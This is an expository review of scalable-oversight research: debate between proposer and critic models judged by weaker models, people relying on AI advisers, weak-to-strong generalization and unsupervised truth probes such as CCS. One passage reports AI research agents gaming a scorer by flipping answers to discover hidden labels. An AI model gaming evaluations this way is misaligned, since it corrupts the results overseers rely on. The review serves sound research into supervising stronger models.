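One programming problem shows how a critic can help. The task was to build a tree (a branching network) with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total s. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, which occurs when all the other nodes hang directly from the root, but the proposer's program rejected only totals below n. Without the critic, the judge traced the sample inputs, found that they worked and approved the program. When the critic pointed out the true minimum, that hint was enough for the judge to find the error. It tried three nodes and a total of 3, which the program should have rejected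 because the smallest total for three nodes is 5, and so it rejected the program.

How much debate helps depends on how well the judge does without it. The original instructions told judges to distrust the proposer and construct their own checks, and Qwen3.5-35B sometimes responded by inventing bugs in correct programs. Simpler instructions raised its macro-F1 after consultancy from 0.69 to 0.77 and cut the gain from debate to 7 points. With the larger Qwen3.5-122B as judge, debate gained 3 points under the original instructions and 2 under the simpler ones, and the 2-point gain was not statistically significant.

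Consultancy can also be a weak baseline because a one-sided defence may make the judge less accurate. In June the team added three pairings on competition mathematics, and debate beat consultancy on two. But on two of the three, including one where debate beat consultancy, the judge did at least as well seeing only the solution as it did with debate. On the three pairings where debate helped with programs and grids, it also beat this solution-only baseline, by 15 to 19 points under the original instructions.

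The rebuttals added little. Elasky and colleagues repeated the debates with only the solution and the critic's first statement. On the three successful pairings, the judge gave the same verdict as after a full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. For labelling finished solutions, a single critique worked as well as a full debate and required fewer turns.

### Checking the critic or copying it

Models are often better at checking solutions than at writing them, but this isn't enough to make a critic useful. The proposer's model had this advantage in all five pairings, including the two where debate failed. Elasky and colleagues infer that, for debate to work, the critic must classify solutions better than the judge does from the solution alone, and the judge must check the critic's claims.

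Neither condition held in the two unsuccessful pairings. Their critics were about as good as their judges, and the judges checked less once a critic was present. gpt-oss-20B did some verification of its own in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in 16–31% with one. In one case, the critic correctly warned that a program failed when the input was 0. The judge wrongly replied that the program handled 0 as a special case and approved it with 99% confidence.

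Claude Opus produced these verification rates by reading the transcripts and classifying the judges' behaviour, and no human checked its labels. Elasky and colleagues also warn that five pairings can support a hypothesis but can't establish a general rule. The two conditions failed together, so the experiment can't show which mattered. The successful pairings were also the most capable.

The second condition looks less secure in the June update, which says the judges are "likely just rubber stamping" the critic. The May paper's results are consistent with this: Qwen3.5-122B's stance as critic was right 89% of the time, and its judge was right 88% of the time after debate. The figures were 91% and 92% for the Gemini pairing, and 78% and 81% for Opus. A developer who used the critic's stance as the label, without a judge, would have done about as well.

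The judges did not always copy the critic, though. Qwen3.5-35B's recall (the share of cases it labelled correctly) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong, whereas pure copying would have given 1 and 0. The critic's mistakes were probably also on harder problems, which would lower the second figure even for an independent judge.

Deferring to a good critic does no harm as long as the critic is honest. The reader who questioned macro-F1 also objected that a critic who is free to agree is more like part of an elaborate grader than a debater, and that supervision research should test models with opposing aims. Elasky and colleagues accept that their debates are not adversarial, and they plan to train debaters with both adversarial and non-adversarial rewards.

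### People with a single adviser

Some judges were more easily convinced when they heard only the proposer's side. Opus 4.5 wrongly approved solutions in 16% of its verdicts when it saw only the solution and in 28% when Opus 4.6 defended it, although it also rejected fewer correct solutions. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar effect in people.

The researchers gave 106 freelancers 48 two-option questions each about surgery, contract law, evidence law and Lojban, an invented language. Participants estimated the probability that each option was correct, read GPT-4's answer and explanation, and revised their estimates. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online and gave a final estimate. The researchers told them the AI was correct most of the time but not always; it was right on 75% of the questions. Half the participants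 also received six AI-written suggestions for what to look up.

Participants were right 74% of the time without the suggestions and 73% with them. Accepting every GPT-4 answer would have scored 75%. After their research, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. The increase was smaller for wrong answers, so the research helped them somewhat in telling right answers from wrong ones.

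The conference version, *Confirmation Bias* (2026), quotes participants who found no evidence against the AI's answer and took that as support for it. One wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." The suggestions may have been too poor to help. Experts thought only 39% of the suggestions for questions GPT-4 got wrong were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

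Ten other people worked without AI help and were right 73% of the time. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants in the main experiment. The group is too small to show that the AI's answer made people less accurate, but the results suggest that a careful searcher could answer the questions.

In an earlier experiment, the same team gave 192 people four two-option questions each and let them question GPT-3.5, which had answered three of the four correctly when asked directly. Participants were right 69% of the time, or 73% if they first read the model's arguments for both options. Neither group beat the model's 75%. But when the model's own answer was wrong, people who had read both arguments were more accurate than those who had not, which hints at what a critic might add. The researchers had not planned that comparison in advance, so it needs repeating.

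Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 experiment in which people with an AI assistant outperformed both the assistant alone and people working alone. On factual questions, participants did best when they talked to the assistant least. They may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the assistant's answers on the rest. This strategy raises scores when people know things the model doesn't, but it doesn't help them find the model's mistakes on unfamiliar subjects.

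### Optimizing against the judge

Elasky and colleagues measured verdicts on solutions that had not been selected or trained to score well with the judge. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026) adds selection by the judge's score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each of 28 questions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model, acting as the judge, estimated how likely each solution was to be correct. The researchers then simulated a proposer that submits whichever of n solutions the judge scored highest.

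On the programming questions, selecting solutions for the judge's approval without a critic raised the approval rate but lowered the share of selected solutions that were correct. Adding a critic prevented this. Choosing the most damaging critique instead of a random one made no clear difference, though noise could have hidden a small benefit.

Rebuttals had a larger effect in this experiment than in Elasky and colleagues' experiments. They raised the accuracy of the selected solutions on programming and on ARC-AGI-1, the easier predecessor of ARC-AGI-2, but lowered it on formal mathematical proofs. Even if rebuttals seldom change the verdict on an ordinary solution, they may affect which of many solutions is selected. The judge in this experiment also answered without reasoning first, which may have made its scores easier to change.

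Another 2026 experiment rebuilt the 2018 game in which debaters reveal parts of an image to a judge. The judge sees four of the image's 36 cells. The proposer names one of ten classes, such as the digit 7, and the two players take turns choosing cells. Depending on the rules, the opponent either attacks the proposer's class or names its own, which may be the same.

When the opponent named the same class as the proposer, which the rules allowed, the two tied whatever the cells showed, so neither had any reason to reveal informative ones. In a version with handwritten digits where the judge couldn't see the named classes, the judge's accuracy fell to about 58%, slightly below the 61% it reached with random cells, although the proposer's own answer was right about 90% of the time. Making the opponent wait until all four cells were visible before naming a class restored the incentive, and the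 judge's accuracy rose to between 81% and 88%.

The experiment also tested whether debate helps because two sides are arguing or because the judge is easy to fool. When the judge was trained only on random cells, a lone proposer's accuracy fell by 3 to 23 points across six sets of images as it searched more thoroughly for persuasive cells, while debate's accuracy held roughly steady. But averaging the judge's predictions over random cells came within 3 points of the best debate. When the researchers trained the judge on the game and let it see the named classes, debate had no clear advantage over consultancy. The trained judge had learned mostly to believe the proposer, but it penalized false claims that the cells exposed, which kept the proposer honest.

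Small image classifiers may be a poor guide to language models, which can benefit from arguments as well as evidence. The training also depended on the list of ten classes, because the judge learned to divide its probability among them. Nobody can list every possible program or essay, so a judge of open answers would need a different training method.

### What remains fixed when the answer is open

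In proposer-critic debate, the proposer can write any program, and the judge has no second answer to compare it with. If the program is wrong, the other debater isn't necessarily defending a correct one. This setup is much closer to ordinary supervision than a choice between two given answers.

The verdict can still only be "right" or "wrong". The tree-building program passed four of its ten hidden tests, and the experiment counted it as wrong, just as it would have counted a program that failed only one. On ARC-AGI-2, Opus 4.6 once produced a grid with 165 wrong cells, which got the same label as a grid with one. A binary label is reasonable for a puzzle with an exact answer, but a judge of essays needs degrees of quality so that a user knows how much work remains.

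Partial correctness is already a problem in mathematics. Elasky and colleagues left final-answer problems out of the May paper because a solution could reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. In one pilot debate, the proposer reached the right number by assuming without proof that a certain sequence was the best possible, and the critic didn't challenge the assumption. The solution counted as correct because its number matched the answer key. A teacher would have given credit for the result and taken marks off for the missing proof. The team proposes a rubric with a separate verdict on each step, but then someone has to decide which steps matter and how much each is worth.

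A judge can also record more than approval or rejection. *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments* (2026) includes instructions for judging disputes between AI agents about scientific hypotheses. The judge breaks each criticism into separate demands and labels each demand as answered, conceded, partly addressed or dropped. This shows which objections are still open. But the judge must not consider who is scientifically right, so a bad hypothesis could earn good labels throughout if it is argued well.

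Omissions may be even harder for a critic to catch. Hidden tests check the requirements of a programming problem even if the critic overlooks them, and an incomplete grid fails automatically, but a research plan has no such check. Suppose a plan for testing a new teaching method compares pupils' marks before and after a year of lessons, with no comparison group. Nobody could tell whether the pupils would have improved anyway, yet a critic that checks the plan sentence by sentence may find nothing false. Elasky and colleagues hope that critics will uncover hidden assumptions and confounding factors of this kind, but they have not tested this. A test would need plans whose flaws experts had already identified, and a critic might still raise a valid objection that the experts had missed.

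## Weak supervisors that label yes-or-no tasks

A critic can improve a weak judge's verdicts, but some will still be wrong, and a developer may have to train a stronger model on them anyway. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) studied what the stronger model learns from these imperfect labels. They used a small language model in place of human supervisors and a larger one in place of a future system that knows more than people do.

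For each task they split the data in half. They trained the small model on correct labels for the first half, then had it label the second half, mistakes included. A large model, the student, trained on these weak labels. Another copy of the large model trained on correct labels, and its score served as the ceiling. Their main measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor)/(ceiling − weak supervisor).

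If the supervisor scores 62%, the student 74% and the ceiling 86%, the student has recovered 12 of 24 points, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 50%. A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0. When the supervisor and the ceiling are only 4 points apart, each point of accuracy changes the PGR by 25 percentage points, so a high PGR can reflect a small gain in accuracy. The formula also doesn't account for how well the student could do the task before it saw any weak labels.

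### Three kinds of task

Most of the experiments used 22 language datasets, on subjects such as science, ethics and the mood of a tweet. Burns and colleagues converted all of them to two classes. For example, a multiple-choice question about which gas plants absorb became two items, one pairing the question with the right answer and the other with a wrong one. The student therefore only had to classify each proposed answer as correct or incorrect. If one label still made up more than 55% of a dataset after the conversion, they dropped examples at random until the labels were balanced.

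In the second task, chess, the model read the moves of a game and wrote the best next move, with no list to choose from. In the third, it predicted which of two chatbot replies a person had preferred, using the data that trained ChatGPT's reward models.

| Task | Form of the answer | PGR with ordinary training | What raised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | Correct or incorrect | Over 20% with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | A confidence loss, explained below |
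| Chess puzzles | A written move | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, over 40% when the models were close in size | Passing labels up through models of intermediate size |
| Chatbot preferences | First or second reply | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Training the student on the text of the replies first |

The number of possible answers doesn't explain this pattern. The preference task has only two answers and gave the worst results, while chess has no fixed list of answers and did well when the supervisor and student were close in size. Burns and colleagues leave the gap between the language and preference results as an open question. The gap may exist because the student's pretraining data contained plenty of school science but little about what ChatGPT's raters liked.

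The chess results also show why the student's starting point matters. The models had seen many chess games in pretraining, and some students with very weak supervisors did worse at the puzzles than the same model with no puzzle training. These students could still have a positive PGR because they beat their supervisors.

### How a student can outgrow its teacher's mistakes

Suppose a small model labels hotel reviews as positive or negative and is right 70% of the time, with its errors falling at random. Of 100 reviews full of warm praise, it labels about 70 "positive" and 30 "negative". Nothing in the text distinguishes the 30 from the 70, so a student model trained on these labels fits them best by giving "positive" a probability of 70% for every such review. If it must choose one label, it picks "positive" each time and is right about all 100. This doesn't take many examples, since the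 majority of 11 labels for reviews of one kind is right 92% of the time.

Having only two classes helps because the same two labels recur throughout the data, so each kind of review gets many votes. But the argument assumes that the errors are random. Suppose 20 of every 100 reviews are sarcastic, and the small model correctly labels only 4 of those but 66 of the 80 plain ones, for an overall accuracy of 70%. A student that learns the majority label for each kind of review will get all 80 plain reviews right and all 20 sarcastic ones wrong.

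| The supervisor's errors | Supervisor's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 70% | 100% |
| Mostly wrong about sarcasm, random elsewhere | 70% | 80% |
| Always wrong about three kinds of review in ten, always right about the rest | 70% | 70% |

In the middle row, the student improves by 10 points overall but falls from 20% to 0% on sarcasm. A supervisor who checked only the average would miss this drop.

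Burns and colleagues ran a similar comparison on science questions. They first built supervisors that used only some of the features available to the student, so that the student could reproduce their errors exactly. The student barely improved on these supervisors. The researchers then took correct labels and flipped some at random until they were only as accurate as the supervisors' labels, and the student did much better than the labels it was trained on.

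A real small model's errors lie between these extremes. Larger students copied their supervisors' mistakes less than smaller students did, but they still copied some. On the preference task, when the supervisor was much smaller than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping training at the best moment would have added about 5 points of PGR on preferences and 15 on the language tasks, but finding that moment requires correct labels. *Trust Functions* (2026) warns that confidently wrong labels can also destabilize the student's learning when the data differ from what the supervisor was trained on.

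The majority argument is also only one possible explanation. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three that theorists have proposed: the student can represent more than its teacher, it is trained with stronger limits on how closely it fits the labels, or training stops before it learns the teacher's errors. These could in principle apply to tasks with any number of answers.

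### More labels and longer answers

Random errors are easier to remove when there are more than two labels. If a supervisor choosing among ten labels is right only 30% of the time, its errors are spread over nine wrong labels. Each wrong label is chosen about 8% of the time, so the right label is still by far the most common. With only two labels, a supervisor that was right 30% of the time would teach the student the wrong answer to everything.

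A small experiment by Burns and colleagues fits this reasoning. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labelled photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, and was right 56.6% of the time. The students were simple classifiers built on DINO models, which had learned from images without labels. One student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, a PGR of 58%. Another, built on a stronger model, reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of 42%. These figures are similar to the better results on two-class language tasks, so the benefit may come from having a fixed list of recurring labels, whether it has two entries or a thousand.

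A long written answer has no fixed list of options. Suppose a small model writes 20-step solutions and gets each step right 95% of the time. Only 36% of its solutions are entirely correct, and the others go wrong in different places. Almost no two solutions have the same text, so the student model has no majority solution to learn, and it usually sees only one demonstration of each problem.

This argument has a weak point, because a language model learns to continue a text piece by piece. If the same kinds of steps recur across many problems and the teacher usually gets them right, the student may learn the correct steps and write better solutions than those it was shown. That won't help with something the teacher always leaves out, or with a plan for reorganizing a hospital, where few steps recur and no program can check whether they are right.

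### The confidence loss

To keep the student from copying errors, Burns and colleagues added a term to its training that rewards it for trusting its own opinion. For an example x, let w(x) be the supervisor's probability that the label is "correct" and f(x) the student's. Ordinary training pulls f(x) towards w(x). With the confidence loss, the student is pulled towards

(1 − α)w(x) + αh(x),

where h(x) is the student's own prediction rounded to 1 or 0, and α is the weight on it. Suppose the supervisor gives an answer a 30% chance of being correct and the student gives it 80%. The rounded prediction is 1, and with α = 0.75 the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. The student becomes slightly more confident, where ordinary training would have pulled it down towards 0.3. The weight starts at 0 and rises over the first fifth of training, so that the student learns what the task is before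 it starts to disagree.

This raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% when the smallest supervisor was paired with the largest student. With smaller students, it did slightly worse than ordinary training.

According to their appendix, Burns and colleagues set the rounding threshold separately for each batch, instead of using 0.5, so that exactly half of the student's predictions round to "correct". This assumes that half the labels are "correct", which was approximately true because they had balanced the data themselves. If only 3 of the 32 examples in a batch were really correct, the rule would still round 16 up to "correct", at least 13 of them wrongly, and the student would then train on those labels.

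They acknowledge this and, in a footnote, recommend estimating the proportion from the supervisor's predictions when the classes are unbalanced or there are more than two. But a weak supervisor may get the proportion wrong too. They consider balancing practical only when there are few classes. They report that it made little difference for most datasets and a large one for a few, and that confidence losses gave poor results on highly unbalanced data or without balancing. The jump to nearly 80% is therefore good evidence about balanced two-class tasks but little evidence about others.

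Later researchers have kept the method but seen smaller gains. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) uses the same half-and-half rule. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) found that the confidence loss helped slightly. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested text classifiers on data unlike their training data. There, the confidence loss did worse than ordinary training for both pairs of models, with PGRs of 0.5% against 10.9% and 17.6% against 30.4%. Those differences amount to about half a percentage point of accuracy, because the supervisors were only about 4 points below the ceiling. The original gains also came from much larger differences between supervisor and student.

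### Weak demonstrations of written answers

Students can also outdo teachers that write full answers. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) had small models write database queries, replies to users' instructions and solutions to arithmetic word problems, then trained larger models on them. The students beat the small models on all three tasks, which is evidence that the effect doesn't need fixed labels, but they stayed well below the ceiling. The researchers point out that errors in this kind of writing tend to be systematic because they come from failures of reasoning or from social biases.

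Developers usually follow such training with a stage that learns from pairwise comparisons. When a small model made the comparisons, this stage added little or nothing. Ye and colleagues got more from weak comparisons by using them to improve the demonstrations. They trained two students on different halves of the data and had each write new answers for the other half. The small model compared each new answer with the old one, and the researchers replaced up to 15% of the demonstrations in each round before training a new student on the result. The data should improve as long as the small model picks the better answer more than half the time. Performance fell when the researchers replaced answers without comparing them, which suggests that the two-option choice helped even though the task itself was open-ended.

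Written solutions can also be put to a majority vote if they end in a short answer. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to supervise the 70-billion-parameter version on word problems. The supervisor scored 74.8%, the student 75.2% and the ceiling 80.4%, a PGR of 7%. The researchers then had the supervisor solve each problem ten times and kept only the problems where at least 70% of its solutions gave the same final answer. The student's score rose to 80.3%, a PGR of 99%.

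Stricter filtering eventually did harm because most of the problems that survived it were easy. Shi and colleagues therefore had the improved student answer the discarded problems, kept the answers it gave consistently, and trained again. This reached 81.5%, slightly above the ceiling. The method works because a program can count how many solutions end in the same answer, but it would need another way to decide whether essays agree.

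*Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested longer chains of reasoning on harder mathematics. The student was a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, and its teachers had 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion. The table gives the student's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems.

| Student's training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 60.2% |
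| All reasoning from the 0.5B teacher, which scores 32.2% | 52.0% |
| Only its reasoning that reached the right answer | 69.2% |
| All reasoning from the 1.5B teacher, which scores 59.0% | 71.2% |
| Only its reasoning that reached the right answer | 79.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with the true answers | 80.2% |

The student gained 11 points from the unfiltered solutions of a teacher slightly worse than itself. A majority among labels can't easily explain that gain, because the teacher wrote only one solution to each problem. A better explanation is that the student learned the teacher's way of working through problems. The teachers had already learned, through reinforcement learning with true answers, to reason at length, and Yuan and colleagues found that a teacher's ability to set out its reasoning mattered more than its size or accuracy. Keeping only the reasoning that reached correct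 answers helped much more, but that requires an answer key, which a supervisor of a stronger model wouldn't have.

The usual measure, PGR, can mislead, as the second row shows. Training with the weakest teacher lowered the student's accuracy by 8 points, yet the student counts as recovering 41% of the gap under Yuan and colleagues' version of PGR, which uses the reinforcement-learning score as the ceiling.

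Weak supervision has also worked on tasks where a model takes a series of actions, such as running experiments in a simulated science laboratory. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025), students trained on weaker models' records of such tasks consistently outperformed those models. Together, these experiments suggest that a student can surpass its teacher even when the task has more than two classes. Fixed or easily compared answers seem to matter more for how much of the performance gap the student recovers and whether researchers can measure that gap.

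### Methods that use the two answers

The largest recent improvement came from two-class tasks. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 searched for better ways to train a student on weak labels. One task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Two human researchers had reached a PGR of 23% on it after seven days of tuning earlier methods. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work. Their best method also recovered 94% of the gap in checking mathematical solutions and 47% in checking code. Their second-best method recovered 75% in mathematics but made the results on code worse.

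*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, shows that some of these methods directly used the format. One used the order-swap test as a training signal, rewarding the student when it gave each reply the same probability of winning in both orders. The test needs no labels, but it needs two replies to swap, so it doesn't work for a single essay.

Having only two labels also made cheating easier. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they could flip one answer and see from the change in score which label was correct. Anthropic disqualified the cheating it detected. But repeated scoring still allows some tuning to the test data, so the results on mathematics and code are better evidence than the 97%.

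When Wen and colleagues tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, accuracy improved by half a point, which could be chance. They blame the way they asked for the model's opinion. The model had to answer "A" or "B" immediately, and the preferences it expressed this way were too weak to correct the labels. They suspect that letting it reason first would work better, but they have not tested this.

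### People as the weak supervisors

Burns and colleagues describe two ways in which their experiments may be easier than supervising a model far more capable than people. One is that their students were trained on a great deal of human writing, which probably included questions and answers like those in the tests. The weak labels may only have had to draw out knowledge that people had already written down. A future model could know things that no person has written down, which may be harder to draw out. The ImageNet experiment partly addresses this, since the DINO models were trained without category labels.

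Burns and colleagues also worry that a student may imitate its supervisor's errors. A model trained on human writing is likely to be good at predicting what people would say, including their mistakes, but the students had no practice predicting the errors of small language models. To test how much this might matter, they made copying trivial by adding the supervisor's verdict to each prompt, such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" Average PGR fell from around 20% to almost 0 with ordinary training, and from around 80% to about 5% with the confidence loss. The tasks still had two balanced classes, so that format did not stop the student from copying its supervisor's errors once it could easily predict them.

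Ye and colleagues used human supervisors, who had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 responses. One person, asked to explain a random forest (a machine-learning method), described a forest missing from maps. A model trained on the human responses gave the correct explanation, and another person chose it over the original. The researchers caution that people in a hurry may make different mistakes from people who lack the knowledge a task requires. Someone who picks the right explanation of a random forest in under a minute probably knows enough to recognize it, but a supervisor of a much stronger model may not know enough to recognize a correct answer.

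## Truth probes trained on paired yes and no answers

If people cannot recognize a much stronger model's correct answers, their labels are a poor basis for training it. But the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, may still differ between true and false answers, and a supervisor who could read that difference would not need labels. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to do this for yes-or-no questions. Its method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), trains a probe on questions without an answer key, using the fact that exactly one of the two answers to each question is true.

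### How CCS works

CCS first turns each question into a contrast pair. For the question "Can penguins fly?", the pair is "Can penguins fly? Yes", called x⁺, and "Can penguins fly? No", called x⁻. One is true and the other is false, but the data has no labels showing which is which.

The model processes the two texts separately. CCS takes the activations at the last token (the last word or piece of a word) of each, usually from the model's last layer. This gives two vectors, φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻), each a list of a thousand or more numbers.

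The most obvious difference between the vectors has nothing to do with penguins, since one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove it, CCS subtracts the average vector of all the "Yes" texts, μ⁺, from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts:

φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺ and φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻.

Suppose that ending in "Yes" adds 10 to one of the numbers, being true adds 1 and being false subtracts 1. If half the questions have the answer "yes", the "Yes" texts average 10 and the "No" texts average 0. Subtracting each group's average from its texts leaves 1 for every true text and −1 for every false one. If every answer were "yes", the subtraction would leave 0 for every text.

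A linear probe then converts each vector into a probability that the text is true:

p(x) = σ(θ·φ̃(x) + b),

where σ is the logistic function, θ is a list of weights that defines a direction among the activations, and b is a constant. Training adjusts only θ and b and leaves the language model unchanged.

Without labels, training needs some other measure of success. CCS uses two losses, writing p⁺ and p⁻ for the probabilities that the probe gives x⁺ and x⁻:

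consistency loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence loss = min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The consistency loss is 0 when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by giving every text 0.5, so the confidence loss penalizes pairs in which neither probability is close to 0. Training minimizes the sum of the two losses, averaged over all pairs.

If the probe gives "Yes" a probability of 0.2 and "No" 0.9 for the penguin question, the consistency loss is (0.2 − 0.1)² = 0.01. The confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, so the total loss is 0.05. The table compares this with other possible outputs.

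| p for "Yes" | p for "No" | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

To answer a question, CCS averages two estimates of the probability that the answer is "yes":

p̃ = ½[p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)].

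For the penguins this is ½(0.2 + 0.1) = 0.15, so the answer is "no". Because p̃ is above ½ exactly when p⁺ is greater than p⁻, the final decision is a comparison between the two answers, and neither has to reach a threshold.

The two answers can be other labels, such as "positive" and "negative" for reviews, but exactly one must be right. If the question is whether Australia's capital is Sydney or Melbourne, both texts in the pair are false, because the capital is Canberra. The difference between their activations then no longer reflects the difference between true and false, but the final step will still pick one of the two cities. Both probabilities should be 0, but the table shows that this gives a loss of 1, five times the loss for an uncertain 0.4 and 0.4.

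### Results on balanced two-answer questions

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models, all small and old by today's standards. They used ten datasets, on subjects such as film reviews, news topics and common sense, and converted every task to a choice between two answers, with balanced labels. Most of the test sets had 400 questions.

One comparison was zero-shot prompting, which asks the model the question and takes the answer to which it assigns the higher probability. Models often lean towards one answer, so the researchers calibrated this method by shifting the threshold until each answer came up half the time. This calibration, which also relies on balanced labels, raised average accuracy from 62.8% to 67.2%. A supervised probe, trained on the correct answers, served as the ceiling for accuracy.

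| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | PCA on pair differences | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 64.6% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 76.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 59.9% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 66.7% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 78.3% | 89.8% |
| Average | 67.2% | 71.2% | 69.2% | 83.7% |

The table leaves out the sixth model, T0, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. The fourth column is for a simpler method, explained below.

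CCS beat calibrated prompting by 4 points on average, but by less than 2 points when T5 is excluded. It trailed the supervised probe by a much wider margin, scoring 42% against the probe's 67% after the correction for guessing.

A supervisor would care more about whether the probe still works when the model's answers are wrong. To test this, Burns and colleagues put a list of absurd answers before each question, including one that placed the 1992 Olympics on the moon. The accuracy of UnifiedQA's prompted answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the CCS probe's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%.

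This evidence is encouraging but limited. The list of incorrect answers had little effect on most of the other models. A list of correct answers had a similar effect on UnifiedQA, so the extra text may have disrupted its answers in general rather than leading it to imitate falsehoods. The result also depended on which activations the researchers used. When they took them from UnifiedQA's decoder, which writes its answers, CCS's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.

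The probes seemed to detect something common to different tasks. A probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on the other datasets, about the same as probes trained separately for each one.

### How much the pairs contribute

Burns and colleagues also tried a method that used neither of the two losses. For each pair, they subtracted φ̃(x⁻) from φ̃(x⁺). They then used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which these differences varied most. They assigned one answer to questions whose differences fell on one side of zero along that direction, and the other answer to the rest.

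This PCA method averaged 69.2%, or 97% of CCS's accuracy. If we count only accuracy above the 50% expected from guessing, it achieved 91% of what CCS did. The contrast pairs therefore seem to account for most of CCS's success. The two texts in a pair differ only in the answer at the end, and subtracting the averages removes most of the effect of the answer's wording, so truth is one of the few differences left.

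PCA also does something closer to CCS than it appears to. Let a and b be the scores of x⁺ and x⁻ along some direction, after the averages have gone. PCA chooses the direction that gives a − b the largest variance. By definition,

Var(a − b) = E[(a − b)²] − (E[a] − E[b])²,

where E is the average over all pairs. Subtracting the group averages made E[a] and E[b] both 0, so the last term vanishes. Expanding the square gives

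Var(a − b) = E[a²] + E[b²] − 2E[ab].

The first two terms grow as the scores move away from 0, which rewards confidence. The last term adds to the total when a and b have opposite signs, which rewards consistency. A pair with scores of 1 and −1 contributes 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. A pair with scores of 1 and 1 contributes 0, and a low-confidence pair with scores of 0.1 and −0.1 contributes 0.04.

In *VINC-S* (2024), a team at the non-profit research group EleutherAI derived the same result for whole vectors and used it to build a method that weights each term separately. They tested it on models trained to make systematic mistakes whenever a prompt mentioned "Bob". They trained the probes on truthful answers to easy questions, then checked whether the probes could identify the true answers to harder questions that mentioned Bob.

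On average across all the models' layers, the consistency term slightly hurt performance. The best settings left it out and reached an AUROC of about 0.65, compared with 0.61 for a version equivalent to PCA on the pairs. The team warned that all the effects were small and described the project's empirical work as largely unsuccessful.

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, removed one CCS loss at a time and found that accuracy depended more on the confidence loss than on the consistency loss. They used Llama-2-7b and five datasets on which CCS works well. Accuracy ranged from 87% to 100% with both losses, from 81% to 100% without the consistency loss, and from 60% to 70% without the confidence loss.

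The confidence loss in CCS was supposed to prevent the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. Schouten and Bloem replaced it with other ways of blocking the 0.5 solution, but accuracy didn't recover, so the loss must also do something else. They found that it steers the probe towards directions along which the activations vary a lot, and with contrast pairs, truth is often one of these directions. So CCS depends heavily on having two mutually exclusive answers to build its pairs from, but the rule that their probabilities add up to 1 seems to matter much less.

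But truth isn't always the direction of greatest variation. When Schouten and Bloem took activations at the full stop after the answer, PCA scored 51% to 56% on three datasets where CCS scored 92% to 98%, because truth was only the second or fourth strongest direction. Their method finds directions in which the two halves of a pair cancel out, relative to how much the activations vary in that direction overall. It matched CCS on all three datasets and needed no random starting weights.

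### The sign problem

The first two rows of the loss table describe opposite answers to the penguin question, and their losses are identical. CCS can therefore sort questions into two groups, but its loss doesn't determine whether a high score means "true" or "false". PCA has the same problem, because the data has the same variance along a direction and its opposite.

Burns and colleagues scored each probe in both orientations on the test questions and kept the higher accuracy. Choosing the orientation this way requires the correct answers, so the evaluation was not completely unsupervised. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, also orient their unsupervised probes by choosing the direction with the higher AUROC.

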